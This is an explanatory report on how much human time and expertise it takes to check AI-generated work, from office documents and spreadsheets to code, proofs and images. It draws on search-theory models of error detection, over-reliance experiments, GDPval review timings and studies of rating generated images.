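# How much human time and expertise it takes to check AI work, by type of output

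## What it means to check a piece of work, and how the cost is measured

Checking a piece of work means deciding whether it is good enough to use. Editors, auditors and journal referees have long done this for work by people, and anyone who asks an AI system for a document, a picture or a program now has the same job. Generative AI (software that produces new text, images or code on request) can produce in seconds a draft that would take a person hours. Some of those drafts contain errors, often plausible ones, and the person who uses a draft is responsible for it, so part of the time saved in writing is spent on checking.

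Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. This figure is self-reported. How long people take to check, and how much they catch, depends heavily on what they are checking.

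### One request, five answers

Suppose a courier firm asks an AI system for the shortest round trip through its twenty delivery stops.

If an AI draws a delivery route on a map, anyone can see within seconds whether the line reaches all twenty stops and returns to the depot. A paragraph about the route takes longer to check, because the checker has to find and read a source for each claim, such as the route's length or whether a certain bridge is open to vans. A program that computes routes for any list of stops needs a programmer to check it. The programmer can run it on a few lists and look at the results, but the delivery firm will use it on lists that nobody tried, so the programmer also has to read the code or devise tests for the cases most likely to break it.

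A proof that no shorter route exists is even harder to check. Drawing the route on a map doesn't rule out a shorter one, so a mathematician has to follow the argument line by line, and one wrong step can invalidate it. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean checks the steps, but the mathematician still has to make sure that the theorem is the one the firm wanted. Last, the answer could be a plan to reorganise vans, shifts and depots around the new route over the coming year. An experienced manager can spot missing steps and costs that do not add up, but nobody knows whether the plan works until the firm has tried it.

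Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sorts tasks in a similar way. The list of things that are easy to check includes whether an image looks good, whether a formalised proof is sound and whether code passes a specific test. The list of things that are hard to check includes whether a human-written proof is sound and whether code fulfils a specification. Code and proofs appear on both lists, so the effort required depends on the question the checker has to answer as well as the type of output.

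Checking a long argument takes more than reading it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the steps in verifying a scientific paper: the reader identifies the central claims, finds the evidence for each, recovers unstated assumptions, tests whether the evidence supports the claims, and judges whether the methods suit the question. Every new reader who wants to rely on the paper has to repeat this work.

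### The measures

The *checking cost* of a piece of work is the human time and level of expertise needed to decide whether it is acceptable. Expertise matters because a specialist's time costs more, and some work can't be checked by an untrained person however long they spend. Checking should be timed with a clock where possible. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, which is a reason to distrust their estimates of checking time too.

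The *checking ratio* is the time it takes to check a piece of work divided by the time a skilled person needs to produce it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, of 109 minutes for review and 404 minutes for production, which give a ratio of 0.27. When the ratio is close to 1, having an AI do the work saves little time.

Two measures describe how well someone checks work. The *detection rate* is the share of real errors the checker finds, and *false alarms* are pieces of sound work the checker rejects. Both are needed because a checker who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the sound work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a test of interface prompts meant to make writers think harder about AI drafts, scores the two separately, counting doubt about an error-free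 draft as under-reliance and a missed error as over-reliance.

The user of the work cares about *escaped errors*, those still in the work when it goes into use after checking. If 10% of drafts contain an error and the checker catches nine in ten of those, 1% of all drafts go out with an error. If more drafts contain errors and the checker catches the same share, more go out wrong.

All of these except the times require *ground truth*, the correct answer, known independently of the checker's judgement. It may be available at once, as with a spreadsheet total, or only after years, as when a lender waits to learn whether a borrower repays. Even then, the outcome is an imperfect measure of the judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The same advice turns out right once and wrong once,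 though nobody could have told the cases apart.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

A *specification* states what the work is supposed to do or show. The courier firm's specification is to visit all twenty stops, return to the depot, and travel no further than necessary. A program can pass every test and still break this specification on a list of stops that nobody tested. It can also meet the specification and still be the wrong program, because the customer at the twelfth stop accepts deliveries only before nine in the morning and nobody wrote that down. Finding this second fault takes someone who knows the business, because checking the code against the specification won't reveal it.

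An explicit specification lets the firm hand part of the checking to software or to a person with less training. Judging whether the specification was the right one is a different task, with no set answer to check against. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychology of group decisions. "Intellective" tasks, such as arithmetic, have a demonstrably correct answer within some agreed system, while "judgmental" tasks depend on taste or values and have no such answer. Even for intellective tasks, a checker who could not have solved the problem needs enough expertise to recognise a correct solution.

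Neither of the two kinds of judgement always takes longer. Ma separates the validity of a paper (whether its claims follow from its evidence) from its novelty and significance, which depend partly on what a field already knows and cares about. A reviewer can often form a first opinion of novelty and significance from the abstract, though that opinion is harder for anyone else to confirm than a judgement of validity, which takes hours of tracing claims back to the evidence.

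*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to use limited human effort to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. This definition combines two that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys methods for scalable oversight, including setting AI systems against each other, having AI give feedback according to written principles, and splitting a hard evaluation into parts small enough for a person to judge.

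### Checking as a search

Someone checking a draft has no obvious point at which to stop, whereas a writer usually knows when a draft is finished. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains that the checker doesn't know in advance whether the draft contains errors, what kind they might be, or where they might be.

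People who search for lost ships and aircraft face the same difficulty and have a theory for it. The American mathematician Bernard Koopman set out its foundations in a 1946 report for the US Navy and later worked out how best to divide a limited amount of searching among many possible locations. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the rule, which is to put each further hour where it adds most to the chance of finding the target. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020) applied Koopman's results to the missing airliner MH370.

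Lijo, an independent researcher, takes the simplest case, with a single place to search, and applies it to AI drafts. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If the error is there, finding it takes *k* minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes of checking is

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

This is the standard exponential curve of search theory. The checker has a 63% chance of having found the error after *k* minutes, 86% after 2*k*, and 95% after 3*k*, so each additional *k* minutes raises the chance by less.

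An error that the checker finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, to whoever has to deal with it. More checking is worthwhile as long as an extra minute saves more than a minute of expected trouble. At the start, checking saves trouble at a rate of *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes per minute spent. If that rate is below one, checking never pays, which gives a threshold for the error rate:

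threshold = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the return on a further minute shrinks as the search goes on, and it falls to exactly one minute at

best checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / threshold)

Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair, or 600 minutes (ten hours) to unwind if it gets through, and 10% of drafts contain an error. None of the table's three values of *k* was measured. Lijo's example sets *k* at 5 minutes, and the other two values illustrate a flaw that the eye catches almost at once and a flaw that takes an hour to find.

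| Mean time to find an error (*k*) | Threshold error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that go out wrong | Expected cost per draft, all told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 minutes | 0.017% | about 40 seconds | 0.017% | about 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0.85% | about 12 minutes | 0.85% | about 18 minutes |
| 60 minutes | about 10.2% | none | 10% | 60 minutes |

The last column adds the time spent on checking and repairs to the time later lost to escaped errors. In the bottom row, checking would take more time than it saved, even though one draft in ten goes out wrong and the errors waste an average of an hour per draft. Checking becomes worthwhile again when escaped errors do more damage. If each one wasted 6,000 minutes, the threshold for hour-long searches would drop to about 1%, and the best checking time would be roughly two hours and twenty minutes.

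The decision depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error could do. Cook plots these as the two axes of a chart in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*. Image generation is low on both, since people can judge an image by looking at it and a bad one seldom does harm. Code can fall anywhere on the chart, depending on who asked for it and what it will run.

When the share of drafts with errors is above the threshold, a checker who follows the formulas lets errors through at exactly the threshold rate, however good the drafts are. Suppose the AI improves and only 2% of its drafts contain an error. With *k* at 5 minutes, the checker now spends about 4 minutes on each draft instead of 12, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Further improvement shortens the checking but doesn't lower that rate until the drafts are good enough that the checker stops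 checking them altogether.

This result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, which are that a draft holds at most one error that matters, that detection follows the exponential curve, and that the checker knows the error rate. The model also leaves out false alarms and treats repaired drafts as sound. The exponential curve is especially important, because the logarithmic rule for checking time failed when Lijo substituted curves of other shapes. A checker can do better than the curve on a short document by going through every figure in it. A checker without the necessary expertise does worse, because detection levels off below 100% however long the search lasts. The value of *k* may also change as AI improves. Human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that very accurate output can take more work to verify.

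*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a related model in which the worker also chooses whether to give the task to an AI at all. The model allows the same exponential curve, among others. In it, a tiny difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to verify AI output carefully and the other to pass it on unread. Both act rationally given their own incentives, but their employer, who bears more of the damage, may be worse off than before the AI arrived.

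### When the checker trusts the work too much

The weakest of these assumptions is probably that the checker knows the error rate. Learning it requires a set of audited drafts, which few people have. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions in which people overestimated how accurate AI answers were. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

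In the search model, such over-trust makes work faster but worse. If the checker in the middle row of the table believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do, the checking time that seems best to them falls from 12 minutes to about 50 seconds, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises tenfold, to 8.5%. This saves 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the net result is a loss of more than 33 minutes per draft once the later damage is included. A checker who wrongly believed that every draft contained an error would lose much less, only about 7 minutes per draft. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that, for a detection curve of any shape, a checker who believes the error rate is lower never checks longer and never lets fewer errors through.

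Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings, and 30% of the drafts contained one planted error. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Whenever an error got through, the reviewer had not looked at a line that exposed it. The instructions also stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so the result shows how a cost-minimising checker acts on a false belief, but it is little evidence of how people form such beliefs.

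For people, the evidence is less direct. In *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which they gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that they had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant made participants more confident even after errors. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

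The best-known field experiment also fits the pattern. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4 as of spring 2023. Those who worked without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the correct answer. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes, and 70.6% were correct. A third group, which also received guidance on using GPT-4, took 26 minutes, and 60% were correct. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance. Lijo is rightly more cautious, because people who knew the error rate but had little at stake would also check little, and the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The consultants did have something at stake, since the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition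 that counted towards their bonuses, but it is unknown how much that mattered to them compared with finishing sooner.

### What makes work easy to check

If the error rate is above the threshold, a lower *k* reduces both the escaped errors and the total cost. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps lower *k* only so far as it lets the person verify the answer itself. An account of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't let them do that.

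Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let a person verify its answer. In the five tasks where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations caused the improvement. This pattern supports their theory, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because they sorted the tasks themselves and already knew the results.

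Their standard example is a maze. If an AI is asked whether there is a way through and highlights a path, anyone can confirm the answer by following the line. When an AI judges a film review to be positive, highlighting the words that most influenced it doesn't let anyone confirm the judgment, because a review can praise the special effects and still pan the film. Verification may also work in only one direction. If a highlighted path crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. A single highlighted path also can't show that it leads to the nearest of several exits, which is the courier firm's problem with its map.

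*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports the argument with a study in which participants checked AI answers against a source text. They used the full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or an explanation by a language model. Passages and explanations both sped up checking, but explanations led people to rely on the AI's answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy on simple tasks, though the full document may still be the safer choice for complex ones.

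Whether people check at all also depends on how much effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

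When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, where it saved little effort, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest. Spelling out the same path in words ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, because following the words through the maze was also hard. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

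These results suggest that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose how much effort to put into checking, and only partly because of a fixed weakness in human judgement. However, checking a maze takes no expertise, and a path through a wall is easier to spot than most errors. In the most extreme version, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

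## Office documents, spreadsheets and slides

Checking a sales forecast or a legal memo takes someone who knows the field and has the source files open. The largest set of timings for this kind of work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). It collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and shop supervisors, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, which is a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, or sometimes a video or an engineering drawing.

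OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and had AI models attempt them. Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choice in writing. The blinding was imperfect because some models had recognisable habits. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

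Monitoring software recorded how long experts took to grade a task for the first time, which averaged 109 minutes, worth about $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, so checking took 27% as long as doing the work. The 404-minute average is based on times reported by the professionals who wrote the tasks, and reviewers corrected those that looked wrong. A summary table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 19%.

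Both averages pool every occupation and file format, and the tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours. The dollar figures work out to about $47 per hour of review and $54 per hour of production, which suggests that review takes up a larger share of the time in lower-paid occupations.

### What the experts did in 109 minutes

The experts in GDPval compared pieces of work and did not certify that any were free of errors. A grader ranking two spreadsheets can stop once one is clearly better, even if both contain a wrong total, so an auditor who must vouch for every figure could take much longer. A manager who set the task and has only one draft to read could well be faster than the graders, who had to learn an unfamiliar task and open at least two sets of files.

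The time needed to check these files also depends on the type of error. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A reader sees these errors on opening the file, and the AI can detect them too. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. But all the models also sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and a grader can catch those errors only by going back to the reference files or redoing the calculation.

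Nobody planted errors in the work or audited what the graders approved, so GDPval doesn't measure what share of errors graders catch or how many they miss. As Lijo points out, its calculations of time saved assume that review is perfect.

### The speed limit

If an expert reviews every draft, a task takes at least 109 minutes, however fast the AI is. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes, so the workflow can be at most about 3.7 times faster. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, which lowers the limit to 3.56. The same calculation for cost gives a limit of 361/86, or about 4.2 times cheaper. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the review.

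The limit doesn't depend on how good the drafts are, but it does depend on whether the unaided route includes review. Supervisors often review people's work too, and if that review also took 109 minutes, the unaided route would take 513 minutes and the limit would rise to 4.7. A firm can also exceed the limit by reviewing faster or by reviewing only some of the drafts, but more errors may get through.

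The actual gain is smaller than the limit because some drafts fail. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the draft, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

If a person reviews the model's draft and redoes the task by hand when the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*. *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time to do the task by hand, and *w* is the chance that the draft is good enough, which is taken to be the model's win rate against the human professional. For GPT-5, *w* was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

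The expert can instead keep asking for new drafts until one passes. This takes 1/*w* attempts on average, each with its own review, so the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5. The gain rises to 1.39 times. In both formulas, the AI saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, about 28%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the expert slower.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that a draft is worthless if it loses to a professional's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the drafts with those two ratings and accepted the rest, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, a gain of 2.2 times, though the work would often be worse than the expert's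 own. Lijo assumes only that repairing a draft takes somewhere between no effort and a full redo, and concludes that the gain from one try lies between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

About 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. In the formulas, such a draft counts as one more redo, which is right only if the reviewer always notices the error.

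### How far experts agree

GDPval scores a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is one minus the absolute difference between their scores, so they get half credit if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two graders each picked a winner by coin toss.

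A simple model can estimate a single reviewer's accuracy from the 71% agreement rate. It assumes that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the answer with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, and *p* is about 82%. Taking the majority view of three experts would raise accuracy to about 92%, but the three reviews would take 327 minutes and lower the speed limit from 3.7 to about 1.2.

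Adding reviewers helps only if the disagreements are mistakes. Some are probably differences of taste, because the graders also considered style, layout and relevance, which may have no right answer. Expert verdicts are therefore reasonable for comparing models over hundreds of tasks, where individual quirks average out, but one expert's approval is weak evidence that a particular document is good. When new experts re-rated drafts with which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the AI's version 23% of the time.

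This problem is likely to get worse as models improve, because agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell apart from a professional's.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Its agreement exceeded chance by about three quarters as much as a second expert's would, at far lower cost. But it agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because it was built on GPT-5 and models are known to rate their own output too highly. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

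### Better drafts, same review

In the 2025 scores, which are now out of date, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that it won 45% of the time on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint files, but only 14% on plain text. The tasks also differed between formats, so this doesn't show that text is harder for AI.

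By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on GDPval, the score that Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI then stopped giving this figure for its flagship releases. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) has Elo ratings from a variant of the test, which rank models against each other, not against people. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

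With the newer scores in the "try once" formula, review comes to take up most of the total time. The table uses GPT-5's drafting time of 4.5 minutes and the original review time of 109 minutes throughout.

| Share of drafts accepted | Expected time per task | Speed relative to expert alone | Review as share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 467 minutes | 0.87 times | 23% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times | 30% |
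| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | about 175 minutes | 2.3 times | 62% |
| 100% | about 114 minutes | 3.56 times | 96% |

Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 saves about three hours per task. Further improvement in drafts can save only one more hour, unless review gets faster. The comparison is slightly loose, because the formula defines *w* as the share of drafts that beat the human's. In practice this makes little difference. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* gives almost the same score for GPT-5, 38.8%, counting wins and draws together.

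### Times from people at work

The formula estimates the speedup for a hypothetical expert. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports how long real experts took to do the same 220 tasks with or without AI. Those with AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window, and their times include prompting, waiting, review and correction. When the results are weighted by the economic size of each occupation, the experts with AI took about 23% less time, so they were about 1.3 times as fast. With Opus 4.7's score of 80.3%, the "try once" formula would predict that they were about 2.1 times as fast.

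One likely reason for the gap is that people go back and forth with the AI and improve its drafts rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. The assisted work did seem better. Another model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat it only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted work. An AI judged these comparisons and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 verdicts. Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, so some of the time difference may come from the people rather than the tools. The 23% also doesn't separate checking from the rest of the work.

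Good drafts may not shorten checking when the checker is responsible for the result. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted patient reports and rated them about as good as their own, with no errors that endangered safety. Review still took as long as before, because the physicians were responsible for the reports and verified everything in them. The sample is tiny, but the result is a counterexample to the search model, in which better drafts take less time to check.

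*EnterpriseVal* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports estimates of total effort, not measured checking times, for ten written procedures on subjects such as dormant accounts and banking regulations. The mean was 27.4 hours by hand and 10.6 hours with a first version of the AI output. For the seven procedures that also had a second version, the means were 25.0 hours by hand, 10.4 with the first version and 2.9 with the second. The savings from the first version varied widely, with one 25-hour procedure cut to 3 hours and another only to 20.

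Self-reported estimates of time deserve some suspicion. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their clinical notes. Of these, 86.5% felt they spent less time on documentation, but that feeling was not associated overall with the measured change in their time. Two other studies of such tools measured savings of under a minute per patient or note.

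The same caution applies to surveys of office workers, which mostly come from companies that sell business software. Financial Planning's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* reports a finding by Workday, which makes software for finance and personnel departments, that people lose about 37% of the time AI saves them to correcting, clarifying and rewriting its output. The survey in TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* found a net saving of only 14 to 16 minutes a week, with checking taking up most of the rest of the time saved. Both surveys found that checking uses up a substantial share of the saving, but they differ widely on how much, and neither is a reliable measure.

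## Images

Everything in an image is visible as soon as someone opens it, like the stray black squares in GPT-5's office files. This makes some questions about an image easy to answer, but not others. A person may want to know whether the image matches the request, whether it has visible defects such as a hand with six fingers, whether what it depicts is accurate, or whether it is a real photograph.

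The later questions generally take more effort to answer, with the expertise needed rising more than the time. Most people can settle the first two in seconds or minutes. Judging accuracy usually takes an expert or a reliable reference. Even experts with unlimited time often can't tell by looking whether a picture is a real photograph.

### Matching the request

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, paid crowdworkers five cents an image to rate how well each image fitted its caption and how much it looked like a real photo. Workers took a median of 18 seconds to give both ratings. Agreement between them was modest, at 0.48 for caption fit and 0.41 for realism, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On harder prompts, with long descriptions and rare words, workers took 14 seconds and agreement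 fell to 0.19 for caption fit and 0.13 for realism.

Some of this disagreement came from vague questions. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues replaced generic rating labels with a description of each option, and agreement on the fit rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

Another remedy is to split the request into parts. In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), people checked 600 images by answering a yes-or-no question about each object and each condition. For "a non-wooden bench", they said whether there was a bench and whether it was wooden. One person's verdict on an image agreed with the majority of two others at 0.66 on a similar scale. But in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), raters who judged every word of a prompt separately took about 30 seconds longer per image than raters who gave a single score.

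Software can do much of this work. The program that Elfatairy and colleagues built from object detectors takes 0.78 seconds per image, and its agreement with the majority of three people was 0.72. This is higher than a person's score, but the comparison favours the program because a majority of three is a steadier standard than a majority of two, and because the researchers had tuned some of the program's thresholds on 140 human-labelled images. The program handles only the colours, materials, sizes and positions of 79 common types of object.

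Picking a favourite takes longer than checking a list of conditions. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), choosing between sets of images took 106 seconds per judgement and cost about 50 cents. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.58, depending on the prompts.

Raters need outside knowledge to check some image requests. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) asked six professional raters whether images showed the right landmark, artistic style or named character. The raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time, which fell to 2.5% when they had three reference pictures beside the image. Agreement rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, so the references reduced "unsure" answers more than they reduced disagreement.

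### Visible defects

Raters agree much more about an image's defects when they mark where the defects are. Eldesokey and colleagues first asked six raters to score images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from flaws. Agreement was 0.39, and at least two raters differed by two or more points on 62% of the images. When the same raters instead painted over the regions that looked wrong, agreement on how much of the image was flawed rose to 0.82. For text in images, agreement was 0.63 when raters judged whether the text was correct as a whole and 0.89 when they marked each word.

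High agreement suggests that judging visible defects is often less subjective than judging overall quality, though it doesn't prove that the raters found every flaw, since six people can all overlook the same one. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), four experts rated illustrations for simplified texts. Their agreement was 0.38 on whether the image matched the text and 0.01 on image quality, which is no better than chance.

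### Accurate content

A chart can look clean and match the user's request but still have a bar of the wrong height. The checker needs the data behind the chart to find that error. Similarly, to check a picture of the human body, the checker has to know the anatomy or look it up.

Experts who grade AI-generated medical images find little relation between clarity and accuracy. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, images from DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator, scored 2.00 out of 2 for detail and clarity but only 0.80 for anatomical realism and accuracy, the highest accuracy score of any generator in the study. Gemini and DeepSeek came within 0.01 of full marks for clarity but scored 0.54 and 0.53 for accuracy.

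*Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of this kind. In the study with the most ratings, 33 health professionals judged 110 DALL-E 3 images of normal and malformed hearts. They rated 80.8% of the images as anatomically wrong or fabricated, and 78.1% as unusable for teaching. A 2024 study of corneal transplant illustrations included human-made pictures as a control. These scored 97.1%, while pictures from two AI systems scored 29.2% and 37.5%, so the graders were not rejecting everything.

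Most of these generators are now old and newer ones make better images, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Experts are still needed, because the 2026 studies in the review found that accuracy still varied widely between models and body parts and fell as structures became more complex. The choice of expert also matters, since senior ophthalmologists in one study of eye images were more critical than their juniors. ChatGPT-4o, which also graded the corneal illustrations, was much more lenient than the human reviewers.

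### A skull that passes in five seconds

Suppose a teacher with no training in anatomy asks an image generator for a front view of the human skull to put on a handout. The picture is sharp and well shaded, with two eye sockets, a nasal opening and a full set of teeth. The teacher looks at it for five seconds and accepts it because it is clearly a skull and nothing is smeared or doubled.

An anatomist checks that the skull has a small opening or notch above each eye socket, called the supraorbital foramen, and an opening on each side of the chin, called the mental foramen. Nerves and blood vessels pass through them, and dentists use the mental foramen as a landmark when they numb the lower lip. Neither is in the picture, so the anatomist rejects it. *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, the corneal transplant study, describes earlier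 work in which AI images of the skull were attractive but lacked these same openings, and images of the heart lacked the origins of the coronary arteries.

The teacher doesn't know that the openings should be there, so in the search model from the start of this report, the chance of detecting this fault stays near zero however long the search lasts. An anatomical atlas would help, because the teacher could compare the two pictures structure by structure. The teacher would still have to judge which differences matter, since real skulls vary and illustrators simplify. *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, a critique of AI anatomical illustration, lists invented and misplaced structures among the common errors.

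The anatomist may not need much more time than the teacher. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which readers without AI help took about 15 seconds per X-ray. They were looking for disease in real scans rather than errors in generated pictures, but the result suggests that an accuracy check can require years of training and still take very little time.

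### Telling photographs from generated images

Authenticity is separate from accuracy. A generated X-ray may show a plausible collapsed lung that no patient ever had. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes this distinction for radiology, where a system may misread a real scan or the scan itself may be fake.

The largest experiment on whether people can tell AI-generated images from real photographs is reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). On a public website, 50,444 participants labelled pictures of people as real or AI-generated, making 749,828 judgements. Of these, 539,749 came from the main phase, which used 450 generated images and 149 real photographs.

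The researchers made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept those that didn't look artificial at first glance. They excluded 68 generated images and four real ones from the main analysis because more than 90% of participants classified them correctly. The results therefore describe difficult images from 2024 generators.

After a participant had judged five images, the website set a random time limit for each further image. The random limits separate the effect of looking longer from the difficulty of the image.

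| Display time | Generated images correctly identified | Gain per extra second | Real photographs correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | – | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 1.25 points | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.6 points | about 77% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 0.2 points | about 77% |
| Unlimited | 82% | none | about 77% |

The gains from more viewing time shrink quickly, as the search model predicts, but accuracy levels off at 82% instead of approaching 100%. Results differ widely between images. Participants identified one generated picture 27% of the time after one second and 70% of the time after 20 seconds. They did no better than guessing on 43% of generated images after one second and on 17% after 20 seconds, and unlimited time did not reduce that share further.

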